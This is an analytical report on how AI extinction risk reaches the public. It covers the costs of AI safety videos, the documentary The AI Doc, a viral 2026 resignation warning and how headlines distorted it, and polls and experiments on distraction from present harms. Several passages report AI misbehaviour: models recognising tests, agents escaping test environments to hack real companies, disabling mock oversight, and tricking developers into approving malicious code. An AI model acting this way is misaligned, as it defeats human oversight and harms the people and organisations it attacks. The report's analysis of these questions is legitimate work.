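The audience weight is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for people with more influence or useful skills. It would usually be between 1 and 10, but Abramovitch and Chen suggest it could be a billion for an audience of only the American president. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys something important, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, a YouTuber who explains AI safety. Someone who values four minutes of a video as much as one minute of Miles's videos would give it a fidelity of 0.25. The message weight runs from −1 to 1, depending on how closely the video matches the message the funder most wants people to hear.

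Because of that last weight, the total measures a video's value to one particular funder. If the funder wants people to worry about extinction, a clear and accurate video that persuades them to worry less could get a negative score.

Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* shows how the calculation works. In the film, television writers try to turn a superintelligence into a convincing villain. It lasts 27 minutes and had 507,000 views when a reader of the proposal did this sum, assuming that the average viewer watched a third of it:

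507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes

The film won a $20,000 prize from the Future of Life Institute. If it also cost $20,000 to make, each dollar bought about 228 viewer-minutes. If Shepherd's time and expenses came to $60,000 instead, the figure would be 76. The estimate also depends on how much of the film people watched. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI safety, reported that people watched about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his but only 12% of his most popular podcasts.

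The quality weights can change the result even more. Abramovitch and Chen gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 because many people told them Miles was the first AI safety YouTuber who came to mind, and three said they worked in the field because of his videos. *Writing Doom* would stay at 228 per dollar with weights of 4, 0.5 and 0.5, but would score 2,736 with an audience weight of 12 and the other two weights at 1.

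The better channels scored roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen calculated that paying people an average world wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and that a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about eight, or 24 after adjusting for its American audience. These comparisons favor the channels because the channels' scores include all three quality weights.

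AI Species, a channel that tells stories about AI, and the Cognitive Revolution podcast were among the most cost-effective, partly because they earned money from advertising or sponsors. Videos of five to 30 minutes also did well. Rational Animations, which makes elaborate cartoons, had the most views but ranked eighth because it had spent far more than the others.

The order changes completely when views are counted instead of minutes. One commenter's ranking put Trazzi's TikTok clips first, with 217 views per dollar. That was about six times as many as the second-place channel, 80,000 Hours' AI in Context. Rational Animations had five views per dollar. People disagreed about which count was fairer. A viewer may learn that the subject exists in the first minute and gain very little from the hundredth, which favors counting views, but few people change careers after a 30-second clip.

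Some of the original figures were also badly off, so the exact ranking is of little use to donors. Trazzi calculated that his TikTok score should have been 389 instead of 18, though Abramovitch disputed his costs. Miles thought the estimate of his cost-effectiveness was at least 12 times too low, partly because it left out his popular appearances on another channel, Computerphile.

### Watching, learning and acting

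YouTube can record how long someone plays a video, but not whether they understood it. Watch time also includes minutes when the video is playing but nobody is paying attention. An interactive video could test what viewers learned by comparing their answers to questions at the beginning and end, but hardly anyone makes such videos about AI.

In 2025 the YouTube channel Siliconversations released a video urging people to email their political representatives about AI, using a tool from the campaign group ControlAI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or about one for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video made with ControlAI had 1.4 million views but apparently produced far fewer emails. The Siliconversations video was entirely about sending the email, which probably explains much of the difference. The email counts don't show whether the senders understood the argument.

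The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about these risks, uses surveys instead. Its founder reported in a reply to Abramovitch and Chen that an average of 22% of people changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing an article or video. The organisation multiplied results like these by estimated audience sizes and arrived at 1.8 million people. This extrapolation is much weaker than the survey results because survey participants are asked to read the article, while many newspaper subscribers never turn to that page. The founder accepts that the audience estimates may be too high.

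### *The AI Doc*

The most prominent documentary on the subject, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. An "apocaloptimist" is someone who takes both the apocalypse and the optimism seriously. Daniel Roher, who had won an Oscar for *Navalny*, directed the film with Charlie Tyrell. Roher appears in it as a worried expectant father and asks experts what kind of world his son will live in.

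Roher's team filmed interviews with more than 40 people. After an overview of how AI works, he hears from people who fear extinction, including Yudkowsky. His wife then tells him to find some hope, so he talks to enthusiasts such as the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. He next hears from critics of AI's present harms, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Finally he meets the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Movie Review* that Elon Musk agreed to take part but became too busy, and that Mark Zuckerberg declined. The film closes with a call for viewers to contact Congress and support an international treaty.

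The explanations are for people with no technical background. Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI safety, explains the loss-of-control argument with two comparisons: a machine can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, and road builders don't hate the ants in their way. Both fit the argument that researchers make. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and worries about extinction, thought these arguments were strong but could not remember hearing the word "alignment", the usual term for giving AI the right goals.

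Daniel Kwan, one of the producers, explains in Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc* that they focused on the economic, political and ideological pressures behind AI rather than technical detail because its abilities were changing so quickly. Diane Becker, another producer, told Newsday that the film was out of date "literally the minute we started making it". This focus should keep the film relevant for longer, but viewers may learn more about the race between companies than about how a neural network learns. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* also describes the film as centred more on anxiety than on technological rigour.

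Some explanations are also flawed. Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, object to a speaker who notes that language models pick up patterns, such as full stops at the ends of sentences, and concludes that AI can uncover the patterns of the entire universe. An explanation of one kind of system doesn't support a forecast this broad. Muldowney and Bender also complain that Roher did not check facts and used "AI" for very different technologies, including ones that don't exist. Bender had agreed to be interviewed because she expected the film to make sense of the debate, so she has good reason to be disappointed but is not a neutral reviewer.

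### Is the film balanced?

People on opposite sides of the AI risk debate liked *The AI Doc*. Mowshowitz lists praise from a member of Yudkowsky's institute and from Guillaume Verdon, a leading campaigner for faster AI development who appears in the film. He adds that the optimists offered almost no argument except that technology had turned out well before. He takes this as a sign that there are no good arguments that we have nothing to worry about.

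The choice of speakers is a simpler explanation. The published cast list does not include LeCun, Mitchell or Narayanan, who have all argued in detail against forecasts of extinction. Both sides get a turn, but viewers may not hear the best arguments from each. A viewer who hears the case for danger from people who have studied it for years, and the case against mostly from entrepreneurs, may conclude that no serious researcher disagrees.

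TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* instead criticizes Roher for giving both sides equal credence without confronting the executives' financial interest in what they say. The way the producers persuaded the executives to appear may partly explain this. Kwan told Den of Geek, for *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future*, that executives have no incentive to speak on camera without some control over the message, so the team planned a film even-handed enough to include them. Even so, when Roher asked OpenAI's Sam Altman to reassure him that everything would be fine, Altman replied, "That is impossible," according to TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity*.

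One of the film's most frightening lines comes from Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. He tells Roher about friends working on AI risk who think "their kids won't see high school", according to RogerEbert.com's *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*. This is a second-hand forecast from unnamed people, given without a probability or reasons, but a parent in the audience is likely to remember it.

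The review website Rotten Tomatoes counts 86% of 57 reviews of the film as positive. These critics were judging it as a film, and a reviewer can enjoy a film without being able to check what it says about AI.

### The Center for Humane Technology's part

The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns against harmful uses of technology, was involved before there was a film. In the Center's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, Kwan recalls that Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin contacted the producers soon after ChatGPT came out to ask how much they knew about AI. Harris and Raskin both appear in the film. Raskin says in the same conversation that they had wanted "a *Day After* for AI" for years, meaning something with the effect of the 1983 film about nuclear war.

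The Center has also built a campaign around the documentary. On its web page *The AI Doc*, it offers a discussion guide, invites people to join a "Human Movement" and lists seven principles, such as a legal duty of care for AI companies and international limits on AI. Viewers who take Harris for one of 40 independent experts should know that his organisation helped to inspire the film and is using it to seek political change. This does not make the film's claims false or mean that the Center paid for the production.

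### How many people saw it?

*The Day After* drew more than 100 million viewers in one night. The documentary *The AI Doc* earned $646,020 on its opening weekend, in 786 cinemas, and had earned $1,271,825 after two weeks, according to The Numbers. At $12 a ticket, that would be about 106,000 people. If they all stayed for the full 104 minutes, their total viewing time was about 11 million minutes, only two and a half times the estimate for *Writing Doom*.

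Streaming may have changed this. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), published on 15 September, says that hundreds of millions of people can now conveniently see the film. That figure is the film's potential audience rather than the number of people who have watched it.

Evidence of the film's effect on viewers is mostly anecdotal. Ted Tremper, a producer, says his 78-year-old father, who had never owned a laptop, could explain how the technology works after seeing the film. Kwan describes a screening for high-school students in Salt Lake City, where a heavy ChatGPT user said the film had made him question how he used it. Both stories are encouraging, but they come from people who made the film, and they are likely to remember the viewers it helped. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) quotes Roher that October as saying, "I'm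 really scared."

Other documentaries in 2026 took different approaches. Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, which Muldowney and Bender much prefer, covers the history of AI, including links between early statistics and eugenics, as well as environmental damage and badly treated workers. Adam Bhala Lough built *Deepfaking Sam Altman* around an artificial double of OpenAI's chief executive (Fortune, 2026). Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* opens with Hinton, who says that warning people is now his main mission (Weitzman, 2026, *'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About' Review*). Netflix's *AI Gone Wild* reconstructs a real cyberattack by AI agents, using AI-generated voices to convey the agents' differences and emotional vocabulary (Pozirekides, 2026, *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents' Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack*).

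### A video that teaches the mathematics

Grant Sanderson began a series on neural networks on his YouTube channel, 3Blue1Brown, in 2017. Unlike *The AI Doc*, the series has very little to do with whether AI will end the world. In the first videos, Sanderson animates what happens to the numbers inside one small network that recognises handwritten digits.

Each picture of a digit is 28 dots wide and 28 high, so the network has 784 inputs. These feed into a layer of 16 units, then another layer of 16, then ten outputs, one for each digit. Each unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, which makes

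(784 × 16) + (16 × 16) + (16 × 10) = 12,960 weights

Each of the 42 units after the inputs also has a "bias", a number added to the unit's total, so training has to set 13,002 numbers in all. Sanderson then animates the training, which follows the same process as the worked example with two weights but takes too many calculations for anyone to do by hand.

Sanderson also shows a failure that helps explain AI risk. He begins by hoping that the first layer will detect small edges and the second will combine them into loops and lines. He finds no such arrangement in the trained weights, though the network classifies about 96% of new digits correctly. When he gives it random noise, it confidently identifies a digit. A viewer can see that a system may perform well without working as its designer imagined, and that it can be confident without being right.

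Later videos explain language models, so a viewer who understands them should easily see that "looking up the exact answer in a database" is the wrong choice in Searchlight's survey. The viewer would not learn from the mathematics whether a future system will resist being switched off, and nobody can tell that from a diagram of 13,002 numbers.

*The AI Doc* can hold the attention of someone who wants to know whether to worry about AI, while Sanderson's series requires patience and some comfort with algebra. Good animation can also make viewers feel they understand more than they could reproduce on paper.

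Abramovitch and Chen's formula would probably undervalue such a series. A funder whose preferred message is "take extinction seriously" might give it a message weight close to zero, because Sanderson doesn't make that argument. The series would then score close to zero, no matter how many people had learned from it how a neural network works.

### Who pays for the videos?

Donors worried about catastrophic risks have paid for many of the best-known videos about those risks. The amounts below come mainly from Abramovitch and Chen and from creators' replies to them.

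| Video or channel | Source of money | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational Animations | Grants, mostly from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving | About $4.4 million |
| Robert Miles | Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks | About $300,000 |
| AI in Context | 80,000 Hours | About $126,000 for one video, including staff time |
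| *Writing Doom* | Future of Life Institute prize | $20,000 |
| Cognitive Revolution | Mostly sponsors and advertising | About $500,000 over two years |

Advertising pays video creators for attention, whatever their message. Drew Spartz, who runs AI Species, estimates that YouTube's own advertisements bring in $3 to $10 per thousand views of a long video, and that a sponsor might pay $30,000 to $70,000 for a video with a million views. Short clips earn perhaps a tenth to a hundredth as much per view. Creators who live on this money have a reason to choose alarming titles, but also to promise that a new AI tool will make viewers rich.

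The AI industry also pays for videos, including the explainers and advertisements that Law found companies making for their own products on YouTube. It spends money on politics too. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. That November its advocacy arm, Build American AI, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national AI policy in place of separate state laws. The campaign's budget is more than twice what Rational Animations had received for all its work, and its advertisements reach people who would never search for a video about AI policy.

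Educational videos can also have backers with a stake in the subject. 3Blue1Brown relies heavily on donations from viewers, but Amplify Partners, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, helped fund its first videos on neural networks. Sanderson tells viewers about this funding. Knowing who paid matters more for forecasts of extinction or universal prosperity, because viewers can't check those the way they can check his arithmetic.

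## What happened when an Anthropic researcher warned of extinction in September 2026?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 150 million views within two days. Far more people probably came across the idea of human extinction through this post than saw *The AI Doc* in cinemas. Some of Coxon's former colleagues replied publicly, and journalists then retold the exchange, often changing a number, a date or a speaker.

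### The sequence

- 6 September: Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay calling it risky to race towards AI that builds its own successors, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.
- 8 September: OpenAI announced its solution to the Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow. Coxon posted later that day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, backed him overnight.
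- 9 September: The post had 86 million views by the morning, according to Harding, in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, published a warning of his own. That evening PBS News Hour opened with the story.
- 10 September: Views passed 150 million. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning, and by then Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell".
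- 8 October: AP-NORC published a poll on AI that it had carried out in September.

X counts views, and one person can view a post several times, so Fortune (2026) may have overstated the audience when it reported that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight.

### What the researchers wrote

Coxon's thread was the first of several warnings that differed considerably, though the public soon heard them as one. South First's *‘AI could kill us all by the end of the decade’* (2026) includes most of the thread. Marks's words below come from Marks's own post, Christiano's from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) and Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), and Hinton's from a BBC interview that Semafor also quotes.

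| Speaker | Claim | Chance | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coxon | The people building AI believe "it could kill us all" | None given | End of the decade |
| Hubinger | "AI could kill all humans" | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Marks | AI developers believe it could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | None given | Possibly the next few years |
| Christiano | If people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it, and then "most people could die" | "Meaningful risk" of losing control | "Very near term" for losing control |
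| Hinton | A 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate" | About 10% | None given |

Coxon's best-known sentence is a claim about what other people believe. It would be true even if they sincerely believed the chance was small, because something with a one in a thousand chance still "could" happen. We can check the claim by asking the people who build AI, but the answer depends on who counts as one of them. The typical researcher in the large 2023 survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, with no time limit.

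Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, then made a different claim. "The end of the decade" is 2029 or 2030, depending on how one counts, while "within the next decade" runs to September 2036. If Hubinger's chance was exactly 10% and the risk was the same every year, the annual risk would be about 1.05%, because 0.9895¹⁰ ≈ 0.9. The risk up to the end of 2030, a little over four years, would be about 4.4%. Under these assumptions, a headline that kept the 10% but moved the date to the end of 2030 would more than double the risk for that period. This isn't an estimate of Hubinger's real view, because he wrote "more than" 10% and may not think the risk is evenly spread.

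In a second post, which got much less attention, Hubinger called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, NDTV reports. His view of present models fits Anthropic's own rating of its models that June. Someone who had heard only about the first post might reasonably have wondered whether current chatbots were safe to use.

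Christiano's warning had two conditions, which some readers never saw. Axios printed both "ifs", but Semafor and The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* began the quotation at "Most people could die". Both mentioned the loss of control he feared, but the sentence reads quite differently without the conditions. It also refers to "most people", not all humans.

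### What the headlines did to it

On the morning of 9 September, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quoted Coxon, Hubinger and Marks accurately and with links. The headline kept "could" but left out the 10% and the time limit. Their opening sentence attributed to all three men the warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", but only Coxon had given that time limit. Raw Story's *AI whistleblowers sound blaring alarm for end-of-decade doom* (2026), which retold the Axios story within two hours, also attributed to three researchers a warning of death before the decade is over.

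Other headlines mixed the posts in different ways. *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) combined Hubinger's number and Coxon's date into a forecast that neither had made. The article credits the 10% to Hubinger and gives the right period, so the headline misled only people who read no further. But it quotes Hubinger as saying that Anthropic has "no plan" for aligning superintelligence, when he wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan" and was trying its best.

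*Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* (Leong, 2026) makes the opposite error, attributing Hubinger's date to Coxon. It also calls Coxon a safety researcher, though he had worked on pre-training. *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* (Williamson, 2026) puts the wrong time frame inside quotation marks, although the article quotes the sentence correctly. *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026), from the entertainment site TheWrap, has one of the most accurate headlines. The full headline keeps "could" and "by the end of the decade", and says that current staff agreed.

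The Information also published *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*. Coxon's thread was about systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", which is closer to the researchers' argument about loss of control than to the film. It has no robots, no computer that wakes up and no machine that hates anyone. According to the summary below the headline, a safety researcher warned that his company believes AI "could kill all humans" within a decade. Those are Hubinger's words, but the summary omits the 10% probability he gave, which he had presented as a personal view.

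Newport, a critic, quoted Hubinger correctly in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, but the headline presented the warning as a threat.

Some changes made the story less frightening. Fortune said that "some" people working on AI believe it could "threaten human life", which is milder than Coxon's sentence on both counts. In its introduction, PBS told viewers about AI that "could eventually" advance beyond human control, without giving a date. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026) pointed out that Coxon was not talking about today's chatbots, and that nobody could independently verify what executives had told him in private. Journalists rarely dropped the word "could". They were much more likely to leave out the probability, the conditions attached to it and the name of the person who had estimated it.

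Even when quoted accurately, a 10% estimate can mean different things to different readers. Axios suggests that inside a laboratory it may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear a safety alarm, as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave the next generation of aircraft a one in ten chance of catastrophe. The comparison helps explain why people were upset, but Boeing could base its figure on millions of flights, and Hubinger has no comparable data. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that such a number is not a measurement.

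### What evidence did anyone give?

Coxon gave almost no examples in his thread. He predicted superhuman systems "soon" and supported this by saying that everyone had seen the progress. OpenAI's mathematical result that day would have been a fair example, but he didn't use it. He mentioned one incident, in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. He used it to argue that American companies were now more likely to agree to slow down.

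Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) quotes him saying in an interview that models "know when they're being tested", which he called a daily fact of working with them. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* summarises his Wall Street Journal interview, in which he said that events could slip beyond human control by the end of 2027. This further date refers to loss of control rather than extinction.

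Marks gave the most detail. He wrote that AIs from several developers had recently hacked out of secure test environments and into real companies without being asked. He also wrote that researchers can "nudge" AIs towards better behaviour but can't reliably align them, and that the plan, if there is one, is for AIs to become good enough at alignment to train their successors. TechSpot (2026) listed further incidents, including agents that took over a German wiki and tried to trick developers into approving malicious code.

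The break-ins are stronger evidence than the laboratory experiments in which models disabled pretend oversight, because the models broke into real companies. But Nolan reports that the incidents happened during tests of the models' hacking abilities, and a model told to hack is more likely to hack the wrong target than one doing an unrelated task, such as booking a holiday. OpenAI and Anthropic took the incidents seriously enough to pause some training while they investigated.

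But the incidents met the three conditions for loss of control (ability, tendency and opportunity) only on a small scale. To cause extinction, AI systems would also need abilities that no present model has, and the posts offered only a forecast about self-improvement to support the idea that systems would gain them. VandeHei and Allen thought it reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models, but admitted that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise".

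### Why believe Coxon?

The main reason people gave for trusting Coxon was that he had given up his Anthropic shares. Employees have to stay six months before they own any, and he left after four. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Anthropic may soon be worth $2 trillion, and giving up shares in it makes a publicity stunt on the company's behalf less likely. It is evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right.

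He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer and Anthropic's rival, so he could have gained from trouble at Anthropic. That motive looks weak, because his thread attacked both companies and called for measures that would slow both.

He had spent only four months at the company he was leaving, which also counts against him. He had worked in the industry for about three years, but designing safety measures wasn't his job. In the thread he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In the Axios interview he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners under pressure later. That considerably qualifies what he wrote, and far fewer people will have seen it than saw the thread. It also makes "whistleblower", the word in Axios's headline, a slightly odd description of someone who disclosed no hidden wrongdoing.

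Hubinger's reply changed the story because he still worked at Anthropic and led the relevant team. But Anthropic was weeks away from offering its shares to the public, with a listing possible by mid-October, and Axios reports that many people took his post for either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Frightening claims can advertise a product's power, but few companies would choose that moment for their own safety lead to write that they lack a plan. David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, instead demanded that the share sale stop until someone had investigated the claims. Anthropic told CNBC that it had always been open about "unprecedented risks".

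### The people who rejected it

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the warning a "doom loop". In The Next Web's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026), he attributed it to "fear of data centers, fear of change" and other worries that had come together in "one well-written tweet". He thought the free market and cooperation with government could deal with any harms.

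Michael may have been right about why so many people shared the post, but their reasons don't show whether it was correct. He also had a quarrel with Anthropic, which the Pentagon was fighting in court over limits on military use of its models. He told reporters the same day that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, had a more substantial objection. He regarded cyberattacks and disinformation as serious risks but told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. Coxon's thread doesn't describe one. Axios published a short list of dangers, including biological weapons and AI that copies itself and resists shutdown, but the list doesn't show how any of them would reach everybody.

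In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complained that the thread was vague, offered no proof and didn't tell people what to do. She wanted emails, screenshots and examples of leaders ignoring warning signs. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting". They had a point about the lack of evidence but were too harsh about remedies, because Coxon suggests that American laboratories agree to slow down and, to prevent a global race, perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable. Coxon names no law, though, and doesn't say how anyone would enforce a ban. The thread also gives readers who don't work at an AI company nothing to do, which may be why a friend of Forlini's, an arts reporter, messaged her to ask what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

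### Why this one spread

More senior people had said much the same before. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million in its first 48 hours. Coxon's post drew about 25 times as many views as Leike's, though it offered no more evidence.

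Lichtenberg explains this partly by timing. By September most Americans opposed the rapid building of data centres, and the summer's break-ins had given people a concrete example of AI misbehaving. He also describes an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a claim coming to seem more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. One popular account shares a post, and others see that it is popular and share it too. The singer Sheryl Crow eventually recommended this one on Instagram. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so nobody can judge from the 150 million views whether this one was true.

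Seven months earlier, in the same month as Sharma's resignation, an essay by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, had also drawn tens of millions of views on X. In "Something Big Is Happening", Shumer wrote that AI could now do the technical part of his job, that other office workers would soon have the same experience, and that the moment felt like February 2020, just before Covid changed everyone's life. He wrote mainly about work and gave readers things to do, such as practising with the best models and saving money, whereas Coxon warned mainly of extinction and directed his advice at laboratory researchers. Shumer's essay did not spread much further than Coxon's warning, even though people in Trippenbach's survey preferred messages about jobs. A warning about extinction can evidently hold a mass audience when the messenger and the moment are right.

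### Did public opinion move?

In the September poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). AP-NORC's own account, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), adds that eight in ten thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control. These figures don't by themselves show that Coxon's post affected public opinion.

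Earlier polls make that hard to believe. Pew found 63% saying "too quickly" in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too fast" in May. The sequence of 63%, 71% and 64% shows no lasting rise.

The two polls also don't show that the post had no effect. Pew reported 16% as "not sure", while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99%, which leaves almost nobody undecided. Among people who chose a speed, "too fast" comes to 75% in Pew's poll (63 out of 84) and 65% in AP-NORC's. This ten-point gap isn't good evidence that the warning of extinction reduced concern, because it may come entirely from the pollsters offering different answers to different samples. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run surveys on AI are rare, with two recurring YouGov series among the few exceptions.

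Asking about the pace of development is also the wrong way to measure the post's effect. Someone can think AI is moving too fast because of jobs or electricity bills and never have heard of Coxon. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a more relevant question from a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Repeating that question word for word with a similar sample would be a much better test, though the effects of the break-ins, the election campaign and the arguments over data centres would still be mixed with the post's.

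Only 6% of those voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction was likely and did name AI, or one in fourteen of those who thought it likely. Among the other voters, about one in eighteen named AI. Because the percentages are rounded, there may be no difference between the two groups.

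## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms or serve AI companies?

Six days after Coxon's post, the American news site The Intercept published *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, in which Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of AI. By then Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who all run AI companies, had joined the calls for a slowdown. Lennard found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. She added that the people who profit from the AI boom will probably also profit from spending on AI safety.

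Even before ChatGPT, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* worried that stories about superintelligence could distract from more pressing issues. People who make this complaint often combine three claims: that warnings of extinction make the public less concerned about present harms, take up journalists' and lawmakers' time, and help AI companies. Each claim could be true without the others, and each needs different evidence.

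### Do warnings make people care less about present harms?

The best argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is that people judge dangers by comparison. A biased hiring program may look trivial to someone who has just read that humanity could end.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice, to test whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

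Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI as a catastrophic risk, one about its present harms, and one about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the three sets would match in style. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

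If extinction headlines distract people, ratings of present harms should fall. These are the changes among people who read those headlines:

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

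Only one of the six changes is a fall, and it did not recur in June. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of those tests would look like real effects by luck alone, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. After adjustment, the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the threshold. The only change in the table that clearly passed was the rise of 0.18 in February. People who had read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing present harms, which is the opposite of distraction.

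The June experiment deserves the most weight because it was the largest and each person rated every statement instead of one from each category. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 for its result on impact, so the true effect was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4 on the ten-point scale. That range makes a large distraction effect unlikely, though a small one is possible.

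The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June on the five-point scale. People still considered present harms more likely. This fits the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which existential risk ranked last.

An important limit of these ratings is that people didn't have to choose between the risks. Someone can rate two dangers eight out of ten and then read about only one of them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people in the first two experiments to rank the risks, but their main conclusion rests on the separate ratings.

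The experiments also can't show the effect of years of warnings. Five headlines are very little exposure, and even the control group had lived through 2023, when the extinction statement and Hinton's departure from Google were in the news. If that coverage had already made people less concerned about bias or lost jobs, it would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. Researchers could follow the same people and their reading habits for several years, but people who choose to read about extinction probably differ in other ways from those who don't.

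In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that debate about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones, which is more cautious than the paper's title. The evidence supports little more than that, but it is enough to make the distraction argument the weakest of the three claims. Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology and has no wish to promote fears of extinction, said when the paper came out that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

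### Does extinction crowd other harms out of the news?

Attention may be more limited in institutions than worry is in individuals, because a newspaper has one front page and a parliament has limited hours. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result, which leaves open how talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulation. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

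Journalists did not in fact write mostly about doomsday. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles from national news sites in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 16,312 that reported some harm or risk from AI. An article could count under several headings:

| Subject | Share of articles |
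| --- | --- |
| Society, including jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Law and rights, including privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Thinking, emotions and creativity | 14.2% |
| Dangerous or abusive content | 8.3% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environment | 1.9% |

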